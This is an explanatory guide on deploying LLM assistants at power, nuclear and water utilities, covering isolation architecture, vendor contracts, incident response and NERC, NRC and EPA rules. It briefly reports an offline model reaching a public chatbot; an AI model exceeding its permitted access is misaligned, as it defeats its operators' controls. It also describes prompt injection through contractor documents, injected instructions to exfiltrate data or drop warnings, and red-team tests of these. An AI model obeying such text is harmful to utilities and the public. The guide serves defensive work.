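CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, includes advice on keeping OT separate from other networks. A "zero trust" system checks each request, even from users and devices on an internal network, and its designers assume that an attacker has already got in. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but anyone with OT can use it. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Guidance* (2026) brought it to water utilities' attention the day after it was published.

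The advice in this guide and the joint guidance can be combined into a complete design for an LLM assistant, although neither document sets one out. Suppose an engineer at her office desk asks why a transformer ran hot last night and what its temperature limit is. The answer needs measurements from OT and a page from the manual.

#### Sending the measurements out of OT

A computer on the operational technology (OT) side sends out a copy of selected measurements every few minutes, so the transformer's temperatures are already outside OT when a user asks for them. The assistant never requests data from OT. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this "push-based" arrangement because a permanent connection from the assistant into OT would also give an attacker a permanent path in.

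A firewall can enforce the direction of data flow with software rules, which someone may set wrongly or later change. A data diode enforces it in hardware, typically with a light source on one side of a fibre and only a receiver on the other. Because nothing can come back, the sending computer gets no confirmation that its messages arrived. The software should therefore number them so the receiving computer can detect gaps.

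The diode blocks commands to OT through this link, but it cannot verify measurements or block other routes into OT. CISA warns that air gaps can be bridged and that removable media, such as USB sticks, are a significant route into isolated OT systems. Vendors' remote connections need their own limits, such as access only during a stated maintenance period.

#### Checking data and documents in a staging area

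The measurements arrive at a staging server in the buffer network between OT and the office. Software there checks the format, removes anything the assistant does not need and records what passes through. For example, if the assistant needs only temperatures to answer the engineer's question, the software removes the sensors' network addresses.

The manual comes from the utility's document control system. When a manager approves a revision, that system should calculate a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and sign it digitally. The staging server recalculates the fingerprint and rejects any file that does not match. This would stop the altered bearing temperature if someone changed it after the manual was approved, but not if the wrong number was already there, so the utility still needs to review each revision carefully.

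Contractors' reports and emails have no such approval, and they are the easiest place for an outsider to inject text. The utility should keep them in a separate index that the assistant does not use for questions about procedures or limits.

#### Searching only what the user may read

When the engineer sends her question, the software looks up her access rights and searches only the passages she could open herself. It must do this before the model receives anything. A standing instruction to the model to keep certain documents secret is not enough, because a user or an injected passage might cause it to reveal them.

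Each passage in the index must have the same permissions as its original document. If an engineer moves to another department and loses access to a substation's files, she should lose access through the assistant at the same time. Many shared folders are open to far more people than need them, and the assistant would make this excess access easier to exploit. The utility should correct the folders' permissions before it builds the index.

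These limits do not stop an attacker who signs in as the engineer. NERC considers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, one of the most effective defences against stolen passwords. CISA advises against any direct connection between the identity systems of IT and OT. Attackers such as Volt Typhoon have stolen login data from office networks, and shared credentials would help them reach OT. The engineer's login for the assistant should therefore not work in the control system.

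#### Running the model without outside access

The model receives the question, the measurements and the permitted passages. The computer that runs it should not have general internet access or be able to send email or change files, so that an injected instruction cannot make it send documents outside. The network should enforce this block, and staff should watch for attempts to get around it, because an OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot last month.

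Utilities need to control how updates reach the assistant. For security software in OT, CISA recommends a staging server that downloads each update and passes it on, so the protected computers never connect to the vendor. A utility can handle model updates the same way and test each one before installing it. The vendor's digital signature shows where an update came from, but not that it is harmless. In one of NERC's scenarios, attackers compromise a supplier's software, and the signed update spreads the malware.

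Even an isolated model can follow an injected instruction to leave out a warning. The engineer guards against this the same way as against accidental omissions, by checking the controlled manual.

#### Logging the answer

The engineer sees the temperatures, the limit and a link to the manual. The answer page should not load images or other content from outside addresses, because requests to those addresses can carry data out.

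In Section 3.2 of the joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to log access to the AI system and track which person or machine sends data out of it. They also recommend data loss prevention, which is software that inspects prompts and outputs for sensitive material. The software can recognise a document label or equipment number, but may miss the same information when it is worded differently. The log should go to a separate server where neither the assistant nor its administrators can alter it.

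A one-way network prevents the assistant's answers, and any commands in them, from reaching the operational technology (OT) network electronically. An engineer may still telephone the control room and repeat a wrong limit from an answer. If a utility wants the assistant to prepare actions, it must open a route back to OT, and the approval gate should be the only such route.

| What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
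|---|---|
| Nothing on the assistant's side can connect to OT | Testers with full control of the assistant's server try to reach OT equipment and fail |
| Only approved revisions enter the procedure index | Testers change one number in an approved file, and the staging server rejects it and alerts staff |
| Users get answers only from documents they may open | Testers ask the same questions from accounts with different rights, then remove a right and ask again |
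| Injected text cannot send data out or start an action | In a test copy, testers plant harmless instructions in documents, and the network blocks every attempt to act on them |
| The log survives an attack on the assistant | Testers with an administrator's account for the assistant try to delete an entry and fail |

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to decide what else to test.

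### On site, in a private cloud or through a public service

The assistant can run on the utility's own machines, in a private cloud (computing capacity that a provider reserves for one customer), or partly through a public service, where the model runs on a vendor's shared machines.

| | On site | Private cloud | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Data stays with the utility, which must secure the machines itself | A wrong access setting or the provider's staff could expose data | Every question sends the prompt and the retrieved passages to the vendor |
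| Control of updates | The utility decides when to install them | Depends on the contract | The vendor usually decides |
| Cost | High fixed cost for processors and staff | Rent, even when few people use it | Low for each question |
| Loss of the outside connection | The assistant keeps working if the site has power | The assistant stops | The assistant stops |

A simple calculation shows how much cost depends on use. With invented numbers, suppose an on-site system costs $150,000 a year and a public service charges 5 cents a question. The costs are equal at:

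150,000 ÷ 0.05 = 3 million questions a year

A utility that asks 10,000 questions a year would pay $500 a year for the public service, plus the cost of contract reviews and security checks. Even with those added costs, most utilities that choose on-site hosting would do so to keep control of sensitive data and to have the assistant available in an emergency, rather than to save money. Diablo Canyon's owner chose it to keep control of sensitive data.

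On-site hosting is safer only if the utility maintains the servers. A small waterworks with one part-time IT contractor may leave a server without security updates for months, while a large cloud provider has full-time security staff. NERC says cloud services offer better resilience and availability, but that the customer and the provider share responsibility for security. In NERC's example of how shared responsibility can fail, the provider's systems work as designed, but badly set access rules let an attacker start new machines inside the utility's part of the cloud and steal data.

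The choice can differ by type of data. A public service is reasonable for published regulations and equipment brochures. Procedures, network diagrams and logic diagrams should stay on site or in a private cloud that the utility has the staff to configure and check. Some grid data is also subject to legal limits on cloud storage.

An assistant that operators need during an emergency should run on site, because a storm that sets off many alarms can also cut the internet connection. It may even belong inside the OT network, with no link to the office network. CISA recommends that each part of an OT network be able to maintain its critical functions without outside help. The utility can test this by disconnecting the site from the internet for an hour during a drill. Wherever the assistant runs, staff also need copies of the controlled procedures that they can open without the network.

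### What the vendor's contract should say

A vendor may add AI to a product that the utility already uses. Section 2.3 of the joint guidance reports that some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work. An ordinary update to a control-room display could therefore open a new route to the outside. Most of the terms below build on the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC. Notice of model changes is an addition, which the utility needs so that it knows when to repeat its tests. The checks also go beyond the guidance:

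| Term | What the contract should state | How the utility can check |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The vendor supplies a software bill of materials (a list of the parts in a program) and says which models it uses and where they run | Compare the list with the installed files and the addresses that the product contacts |
| Use of data | The vendor does not train on utility data, and states where it stores prompts, for how long and who can read them | Review an independent audit, and ask for proof of deletion after a trial |
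| Model changes | The vendor gives notice before changing the model, its settings or its standing instructions | Compare the version in the logs with the last one tested |
| Known bad advice | The vendor reports signs that the product can give improper advice, including cases at other customers | Ask for past notices, and agree on a deadline in hours |
| Switching off | The utility can disable each AI feature without losing the rest of the product | Switch it off on a test system and confirm that its outside connections stop |

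The ban on training with the utility's data is the hardest contract term to verify. A utility could put a unique phrase in its test prompts and later check whether the vendor's new model reproduces it. If it did, the vendor would have broken the contract or suffered a leak, but if it didn't, the test would prove very little. Withholding the most sensitive diagrams protects them more reliably than any contract term.

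Older OT products rarely have a software bill of materials. When one is missing, CISA suggests judging the vendor by how it handles known weaknesses in its other products. The industry has trouble checking vendors' claims more generally, and NERC has called for new guidance on how to do it.

Section 2.4 of the joint guidance covers cloud contracts, which should state who is responsible for access controls, data protection and incident response, and what the utility may audit. A right to obtain the provider's logs within hours of a suspected attack would be a useful addition, because the utility may have no other record of what the attacker read.

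### Responding when the assistant is compromised

An attack calls for a faster response than an ordinary error. A utility might tolerate one accidental mistake in a low-consequence answer, but one deliberately altered document means somebody has access to the files and may have changed others.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to add attacks on AI systems to their existing incident response plans. According to CISA, an OT plan should specify when and where to disconnect systems, and name people who may do so without further permission. CISA recommends reviewing the plan at least quarterly and testing it at least yearly. Disconnecting part of OT can itself disrupt the plant, so it requires the operators' agreement. With the one-way design, staff can disconnect the assistant immediately because no equipment depends on it.

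The next steps depend on the attack. If someone has altered a document, staff should:

1. Switch off the assistant, tell every shift, and go back to the controlled procedures.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the index before anyone repairs them.
3. Compare every indexed file with its signed fingerprint, and check the approved originals against an offline backup.
4. Use the log to list every answer that drew on an altered passage, and contact the people who received it.
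5. Inspect any equipment that staff adjusted on the basis of those answers.
6. Rebuild the index from the verified files, and repeat the accuracy and security tests before switching the assistant on again.

Step 4 is possible only if the log records which passages the model received. Suppose an altered manual was in the index for three weeks and the log lists 40 answers that used it. Staff can trace those answers in a day. Without the log, they would have to question everyone who used the assistant during that time.

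If an attacker has changed the model or its software, comparing documents will not reveal the change. The utility should keep an offline copy of the last version that passed its tests and reinstall that version on a clean machine.

Rebuilding the index does not help if an attacker has already copied it. The utility can change any passwords and network addresses in the index, but it cannot move its substations. It should assume that the attacker knows the layout, and review the fences, locks and monitoring at the sites that the stolen diagrams show to be most important. This lasting exposure is the best reason to leave such diagrams out of the index unless staff regularly need to ask about them.

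A drill can test how staff respond to a tampered manual. Testers work on a copy of the system, where they alter one limit in an indexed manual and let a few staff ask questions as usual. Observers record how long staff take to notice the change and to switch the assistant off, and whether staff can name everyone who received the wrong limit. If nobody notices within a shift, the utility needs to run automatic fingerprint checks on the index more often, because it cannot rely on its staff to spot the change.

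## Rules for power grids and nuclear plants

The law already requires the companies that run the North American grid and US nuclear plants to take some of these security measures. Regulators wrote most of the rules before LLMs existed, and the rules rarely mention AI. They are "technology-neutral", so they cover equipment, information and people whatever software a utility uses.

People who think these rules are enough argue that an assistant is only new software in a setting the rules already cover. They say the rules for secret diagrams apply if the assistant holds such diagrams, and the rules for control networks apply if it runs inside one. They add that an operator who follows its advice is still responsible for the result.

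Critics reply that the rules cover who can access a system and what software it runs, but not how often its answers are wrong or whether an operator would notice the errors. A utility could follow every rule and still use an assistant that leaves cautions out of procedures.

The grid standards protect well against intruders once an assistant becomes part of the control system, but they barely address the accuracy of its answers. The nuclear rules cover more because they also control the procedures that staff follow.

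### Which grid standards apply to an assistant

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. They cover the bulk electric system (BES), which generally means transmission equipment and generation at 100 kilovolts or more, according to a 2026 FERC filing. In Order 918, FERC (2026) counted about 1,673 US organisations that must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards. A utility that only distributes power locally may have few or no duties under them.

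A utility's other CIP duties depend on how it classifies each system. Under CIP-002, it must identify its "BES Cyber Systems", the computer systems whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. It must count a system even if it has a backup. It then grades systems at large control centres as high impact, those at smaller control centres, large substations and large power plants as medium impact, and the rest as low impact. Most systems are low impact, but most requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

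| Subject | Version in force | Version from July 2028 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | CIP-002-5.1a | CIP-002-8 | Identify BES Cyber Systems and grade their impact |
| Access by people | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8 | Train, vet and authorise people before they get access |
| Access over networks | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 | Keep systems inside a guarded perimeter and control remote access |
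| Change management | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Record the approved configuration, and authorise and check changes to it |
| Protected information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4.1 | Identify and protect information that could help an attacker |
| Supply chain | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 | Assess vendors' security risks when buying systems |

Low-impact systems mainly follow CIP-003. Its current version, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026 and requires utilities to know when a vendor is connected remotely and to be able to cut the connection. These requirements cover two-way access but not one-way data flows, according to pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026). They would therefore apply if a solar farm let an assistant's vendor log in to its plant controller, but not to a link that only sends measurements to the assistant through a data diode.

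The standard PER-005-2 requires a utility to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train operators in them and verify that the operators can do them. When a task changes, the utility has six months to verify the operators' ability again. An assistant that diagnoses alarms arguably changes the task of responding to them, but the utility decides whether it does. A cautious utility would treat it as a change and train operators for cases where the assistant gives wrong advice.

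COM-002-4 covers operating instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. NERC's definition excludes a discussion of options, so an assistant's advice is not an instruction. If the operator then phones a substation and orders a breaker opened, that order is an instruction, and the recipient must normally repeat it back. The read-back rule covers only spoken instructions between people, so the approval gate has to provide its own check when an operator releases a command by approving an assistant's draft on a screen.

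### What FERC approved in March 2026

On 19 March, FERC approved the new versions of the CIP standards together. In Order 919, FERC (2026) explains that they let utilities use virtualisation, in which one physical computer works as several separate ones. The older standards were written for systems that each run on identifiable hardware. An on-site assistant may well share a server with other software, so the new versions should make it easier to install one lawfully.

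ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) confirms that the 11 revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028. Its list of upcoming standards contains no replacement for PER-005 or COM-002. Utilities may adopt the revised CIP standards early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026. The earliest adoption date is therefore in late November 2026.

The revised standards also allow exceptions "per system capability". If a system cannot meet a requirement, the utility may use another safeguard without prior approval. A sealed AI product that cannot keep a required log might qualify. FERC worried that utilities would grant themselves exceptions that nobody else knew about, so it ordered NERC to set clear criteria, to make utilities report each exception, and to send FERC a yearly summary. A utility should not use this exception for an assistant merely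 because the vendor prefers not to add a log.

In Order 918, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems from 1 July 2029. The standard requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that it sets no deadlines for responding to malicious traffic once detected. FERC made no changes, noting that utilities must already have incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance.

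None of these changes sets a standard for the quality of AI output. NERC told FERC that it would weigh the risks of AI and cloud use in its CIP Roadmap, so further rules may follow.

### Why cloud services do not fit

Many LLMs run on a cloud provider's computers, and the CIP standards are poorly suited to such services. The standards define a system by its programmable electronic devices, and a utility must be able to show an auditor how it protects those devices. A cloud customer sees only a service, and the provider may move the customer's software between machines without notice. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, adds that the standards rely on a guarded network perimeter, while cloud security depends more on checking identities.

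Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that three cloud activities are effectively "forbidden" to utilities with high- or medium-impact systems, though no requirement specifically forbids them. In *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, Tom Alrich wrote in January that larger utilities could not run grid systems in the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements.

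Project 2023-09 is NERC's attempt to fix this. Its drafting team first tried to adapt the existing standards and add a new one for the cloud, CIP-016. By August 2025 it had found that this needed too many changes. It then proposed a separate "100-series", in which CIP-102 would correspond to CIP-002 and so on. Folkerth, a member of the team who was speaking for himself, describes how it would work:

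- A utility could keep the existing standards for any system with no cloud component.
- It would have to use the 100-series for any system that has one.
- It could also choose the 100-series for all its systems, so that it runs only one compliance programme.

Each new standard would state an objective, and the utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets that objective. This would suit AI products, which change faster than standards do. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts significant new flexibility if the project succeeds. However, a flexible rule makes it harder for a utility to know in advance whether an auditor will accept its plan. Companies that commented on the proposal mostly supported it, but some asked for guidance on the plans and for field trials before final approval.

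No utility can use the 100-series yet. In March, Folkerth gave September 2026 as the target for a first ballot. NERC posted four drafts (CIP-102-1, CIP-103-1, CIP-105-1 and CIP-113-1) for informal comment in July, and Texas RE lists 21 August as the end of the comment period. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that formal voting was expected later in the year.

The virtualisation standards give a rough idea of how long the rest could take. NERC submitted them to FERC in July 2024, and they become mandatory in July 2028. If NERC submitted the 100-series at the start of 2027 and the process took as long, the new standards would become mandatory around the end of 2030, though early adoption might again be possible. The US Department of Energy has published its own cloud security profile, but it is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud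 Cybersecurity Profile*.

### One assistant, in the office and then in the control room

Suppose a transmission utility gives its engineers an assistant that can search diagrams of the control centre's computer network. The control centre is rated high impact, and its network layout is "BES Cyber System Information", meaning information that could help someone attack the system.

#### On an office computer

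CIP-011 requires the utility to protect the diagrams wherever it keeps them, including in the assistant's index, its logs and any backup. The assistant's answers may need protection too. NERC's definition of protected information leaves out fragments that are harmless on their own, such as a device's name or a single network address without context, but an assistant can combine 200 such fragments into a map that is useful to an attacker.

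Under CIP-004, the utility must authorise each person's access according to need and review it at least every 15 months. When someone leaves, the utility must remove their access by the end of the next day. The assistant must therefore follow the access list that applies to the diagrams.

The standards let a utility store protected information with an outside company, provided the utility controls who can both obtain and use it. For ordinary storage, the utility can encrypt the files and keep the key. But an LLM cannot answer from encrypted text, so the software must decrypt the relevant passages on the computer that runs the model, where the vendor's administrators may be able to read them. Before using an outside service, the utility should either get technical proof that the administrators cannot read the passages or authorise each administrator individually.

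Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's compliance monitoring plan places this kind of information under its security risks, so auditors may well ask about the index.

The assistant itself is probably not a BES Cyber System, because the grid would run normally even if the assistant failed or gave a wrong answer to an engineer at a desk. The change-management and supply-chain standards therefore don't apply to it. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, no CIP standard would require the utility to test the new one.

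#### On a control-room screen

A year later, the utility adds live alarms and puts the assistant on an operator's screen. The utility must now reclassify the assistant, considering both its location and its function.

If the assistant connects to the network inside the control centre's guarded perimeter, most of the technical requirements apply to it, even if it only displays text. This is because an attacker could use any computer on that network to reach the others.

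If an assistant stays outside the perimeter and receives a one-way copy of the data, its classification depends on its function. A utility should classify an assistant that decides which alarms the operator sees the same way as an ordinary alarm display, because the two do much the same job. The utility could argue that a wrong answer cannot harm the grid within 15 minutes, because an operator has to act on it first. But an alarm display also only informs the operator, and the 2003 blackout showed how much harm can follow when one fails without anyone noticing. The case for classifying the assistant this way is weaker if it only explains an alarm while the full list stays visible.

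| | Office assistant | Control-room assistant, if classified as high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Protected diagrams | CIP-011 applies | CIP-011 applies |
| Users | Authorised according to need | Also need training and a background check |
| New software version | No duty to test | The utility must authorise it and test its effect on security |
| Choice of vendor | No CIP duty to assess it | The utility must assess the vendor's security risks |
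| Model in a public cloud | Possible if outsiders cannot read the diagrams | Very hard to reconcile with the current standards |
| Accuracy of answers | No minimum | No minimum |

Even the stricter treatment leaves a gap in change management. CIP-010-4 requires a record of installed software and its version, and a new model file should appear in that record if the model runs on site. But as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out, a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without altering the recorded configuration. New standing instructions or a rebuilt index could do the same. CIP-010-5 will allow utilities to manage change in ways other than keeping a fixed record, but its required tests still concern security, so a utility must add its own tests for missing cautions and wrong limits.

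The supply-chain rules are also unsettled. In early August 2025, the cloud drafting team had a working draft of a new version of CIP-013 to review (NERC, *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting*, 2025). The team then turned to the 100-series, where the draft CIP-113-1 corresponds to CIP-013. In May 2026, NERC was asking companies for feedback on a separate project's draft requirements, which would affect how they manage supply-chain risk (NERC, 2026).

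| What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
|---|---|
| A written classification for each assistant, with reasons | In simulator exercises, testers plant wrong advice and record whether acting on it harms the grid within 15 minutes |
| A new classification before the assistant moves or receives new data | The date of each review is earlier than the date of the new connection |
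| The same access rules for the index and logs as for the diagrams | Testers pick people who left recently and check when each one lost access to all three |
| Approval of every model, index and instruction change, even where CIP-010 does not apply | The versions in the assistant's log match the approved changes |

### Which rules apply at a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants follow the NRC's cybersecurity rule, and the systems it covers are exempt from the CIP standards. The NRC also regulates procedures, changes to the plant and the people at the controls, which gives it more ways to limit how a plant uses an AI assistant. The NRC has been revising many of its regulations under a May 2025 executive order, so a plant should check the current text of the rules below before relying on them.

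The NRC's quality-assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, legally require work that affects safety-related equipment to follow controlled procedures, with the approved revision used where the work takes place. These rules predate AI assistants but still handle them well, because an operator who isolated a safety pump by following an AI summary instead of the approved procedure would break the rules even if the summary were perfect.

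Appendix B also requires someone other than the original designer to check safety-related designs. If an engineer uses an assistant for a calculation, a colleague who asks the same assistant the same question has not checked it independently. The plant should require the colleague to use another method.

Under Section 50.59, a plant may change equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis report without prior NRC approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. An office search tool usually wouldn't change anything the report describes, but a control-room assistant might if the report relies on operators to diagnose an accident and act within a certain time.

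That evaluation is hard to do for an LLM. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from decades of records, but few plants have good data on how often an assistant misleads an operator. The plant should use its own test results and, where these are insufficient, not use the assistant for the task. Vendors also want to help with the evaluations. The September 2025 agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a talk by Nuclearn on how AI is changing this work. A plant that used AI to evaluate an AI tool would need a reviewer who worked from the safety analysis report rather than the AI's draft.

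The cybersecurity rule, Section 73.54, requires nuclear plants to protect computers that perform safety, security or emergency functions, along with supporting systems that an attacker could use to harm those functions. It would cover an assistant whose connection could disturb protected equipment. Because the rule deals with attacks, it does not cover an isolated assistant's error that no attack caused.

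The operator-licensing rules set the firmest limit. Only a person with an NRC licence may manipulate the reactor's controls (trainees may do so under supervision). An assistant cannot hold a licence, so it cannot take over the controls. It could advise a licensed operator and perhaps prepare actions for the operator to carry out. But if the operator approves a 20-step sequence with one click, it is debatable whether the operator or the assistant manipulated the controls for the 19 steps after the first. A plant that wants this function should settle the question with the NRC before installing it. Until then, the plant should require a separate operator action for every step.

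### The NRC's search for gaps

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules and guidance could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the rules. It found the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas that might need clearer guidance.

The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis and identified 71 guides with potential gaps, or at most about one in seven, according to Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The gaps fall into eight categories. Those closest to AI assistants are:

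- "implied manual actions", where a guide seems to take for granted that a person does the work
- "special computations", such as a calculation that an AI system might now perform
- software for critical applications
- training and human factors, meaning how the design of equipment affects the people who use it.

The other categories include radiation safety and living conditions at plants that run autonomously. The report also found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps. It recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and documentation of AI calculations.

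An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred five kinds of guidance, from a short desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. The four options it liked least were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, writing new regulations, and changing nothing. In September 2025, it recommended starting with particular uses, such as online monitoring, and letting each part of the agency choose the kind of guidance that suits it.

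The working group therefore did not take "generally sufficient" to mean that nothing needed to change. Dennis reported that, without guidance, both the applicant and the NRC reviewer struggle to judge whether an application is complete. A plant can be legally free to propose an assistant without knowing what evidence the NRC will accept. Until guidance appears, the plant should meet with the NRC early and agree on the tests before running them.

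The NRC held its next annual workshop on AI on 15 September 2026. Its stated purpose was to give updates on regulatory readiness and research and to show how the agency and the industry use AI, not to issue rules. The NRC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" on its website, so readers looking for later documents may need to search for the new term. The new name does not mean that plants have more powerful systems, since the NRC applies it even to software that sorts event reports and to the same 2024 assessment.

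### The charge of a regulatory gap

Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece by Steve Saunders, accuses the NRC of contradicting itself by claiming existing rules are sufficient while admitting it has none for AI. Saunders says four US reactors already use AI in live operation, and quotes an unnamed former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, who calls an analyst's lack of concern "dangerous".

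The two NRC statements are compatible because the rule that staff must work from approved procedures bars them from working from an AI summary, even though the rule doesn't mention AI. The four reactors in the count also involve very different risks. One is at Purdue University, one is owned by PG&E, whose Diablo Canyon plant uses AI to search documents, and two are owned by Constellation Energy, which uses AI for tasks such as monitoring temperatures inside the reactor core.

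Saunders is right that the United States has no nuclear regulation specific to AI, and the fleet-wide launch of NIVA shows that the industry has moved faster than the guidance. AI assistants in nuclear plants are still regulated, but a plant can comply without measuring how often its assistant leaves something out, and the NRC has not yet explained how to measure this well.

New regulations might not close that gap soon. They take years to write, and a rule based on 2024 models would already be out of date. Guidance is quicker to revise, but plants may choose other ways to comply, and it has little effect if inspectors do not ask for the evidence. The NRC could make its approach more convincing by publishing an example of an acceptable test for one common use, such as a procedure assistant.

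### What regulators have agreed and rehearsed

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles meant to encourage beneficial uses of AI at nuclear facilities while keeping them safe and secure. A vendor that sells in all three countries can use them to see what the regulators are likely to ask about. The principles set no pass mark for a test, so a plant cannot cite them as proof that an assistant is safe.

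In a project at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, plant operators and technology developers wrote a mock safety case, the structured argument a plant would make to show that a system is safe, and examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the results.

The example was an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Its task is narrow, and testers can compare its alarms with known faults, but the participants still found it hard to justify technically. They wanted independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the system within the conditions it was trained on. An LLM assistant would probably be harder to justify, because users can ask it anything and nobody can list all the conditions in advance.

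They also concluded that, for uses with serious safety consequences, the plant must keep several different barriers even if the AI is explainable, so that one failure does not cause an accident. For example, a physics model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second opinion beside the usual analysis. This conclusion applies even more strongly to LLMs, because their explanations can be false.

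The participants also warned that live monitoring might shift legal responsibility or the regulator's expectations if the regulator can see the same real-time data as the operator. An assistant could create a similar problem inside the plant. After an accident, its log might show that it had mentioned the right cause in a long answer that the operator had no time to read. Before installing the assistant, a plant should decide whether operators must read its advice during an emergency, and write that decision into the procedure.

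## Rules for water utilities and AI laws that cover both sectors

US water utilities have no equivalent of NERC. Federal law regulates water quality and who may run a treatment plant, but no mandatory national standards for protecting a water utility's computers are as detailed as NERC's standards for the grid. The EU has passed an AI law that covers some assistants in both sectors, though it is often unclear which ones.

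### What US drinking-water law requires

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits and treatment rules, and most states enforce them. The rules apply whatever software a utility uses. If an operator follows an assistant's wrong advice and the chlorine falls too low, the utility has still broken the law.

These rules apply to the result of treatment, so they give some protection against wrong advice, but an error may be discovered only after people have drunk the water. A plant that filters river water must not let the disinfectant level in the water leaving the plant stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Plants serving more than 3,300 people must measure this level continuously, but those serving 500 or fewer may take one sample a day. If a wrong dose is set just after that sample, it could go unnoticed until the next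 day's sample. A small plant that wants dosing advice should therefore install a continuous monitor first, although the rule does not require one.

States also certify operators, under minimum guidelines that EPA published in 1999. Only certified staff may make treatment decisions that affect public health, and a certified operator must be available on every shift. An assistant cannot hold a certificate, so if an uncertified night technician changed a dose on its advice, the utility would probably be breaking state rules. The technician should call the certified operator first.

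America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover computer systems and their security, which arguably includes an office AI assistant. But the required risks are malicious acts and natural hazards, so a utility could complete the assessment without considering accidental errors in the assistant's answers.

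Utilities review these assessments every five years. Systems serving 3,301 to 49,999 people had to certify their latest ones by 30 June 2026 and have six more months for their emergency plans, according to Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks*. Many are therefore updating their plans now and can add instructions for switching off the assistant and working without it. A utility that buys an assistant next year should update both documents then rather than wait until 2031.

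A utility certifies to EPA that it has done this work but does not submit the assessment. EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating these requirements, so certification alone is weak evidence of security.

### The withdrawn cybersecurity memorandum

In a March 2023 memorandum, EPA told states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the inspections that states carry out at each water system every few years. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing that EPA had created a new duty without following the rulemaking process. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined the case. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum that July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

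The association supports a different approach, in which a body modelled on NERC would write cybersecurity standards for water systems under EPA's oversight. That would bring in technical expertise, but the standards could still leave out the accuracy of AI assistants, as NERC's do.

The withdrawal did not affect the duties under the 2018 Act. Water News Network's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyber Attacks* reports that EPA has increased inspections and enforcement of those duties, while its separate cybersecurity recommendations remain advisory.

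### Positions on AI from EPA, the states and the industry

In a June 2026 advisory, EPA treats some AI companies as a possible source of leaks. Colorado's health department (CDPHE) passed the advisory on to water systems in *EPA Security Advisory* (2026). EPA says several AI companies had filed public-records requests with utilities, and one asked for every SCADA log from 2026 and daily or hourly records of flows and tank levels. The agency advises utilities to consider the risks before releasing such data. A publicly owned utility should also ask its lawyers whether the assistant's index and logs are public records that someone could request.

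EPA appears to accept AI for one narrow task, completing inventories of lead pipes. NGWA's *EPA releases new guidance to reduce lead exposure in drinking water* (2026) reports that on 21 August EPA released guidance to help utilities meet its rules on replacing those pipes. BlueConduit, which sells software that predicts where lead pipes are, says that under the guidance, utilities may use AI models to complete an inventory from a random sample of inspections. Staff can check such a prediction by digging up the pipe. The guidance is not an endorsement of assistants that summarise procedures or recommend doses.

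Some states have their own binding rules. New Jersey requires water systems with more than 500 service connections to have a cybersecurity programme. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy when certain AI systems fully or partly control critical infrastructure. An assistant that only gives advice probably does not "control" infrastructure under the Act, but one that prepares commands might.

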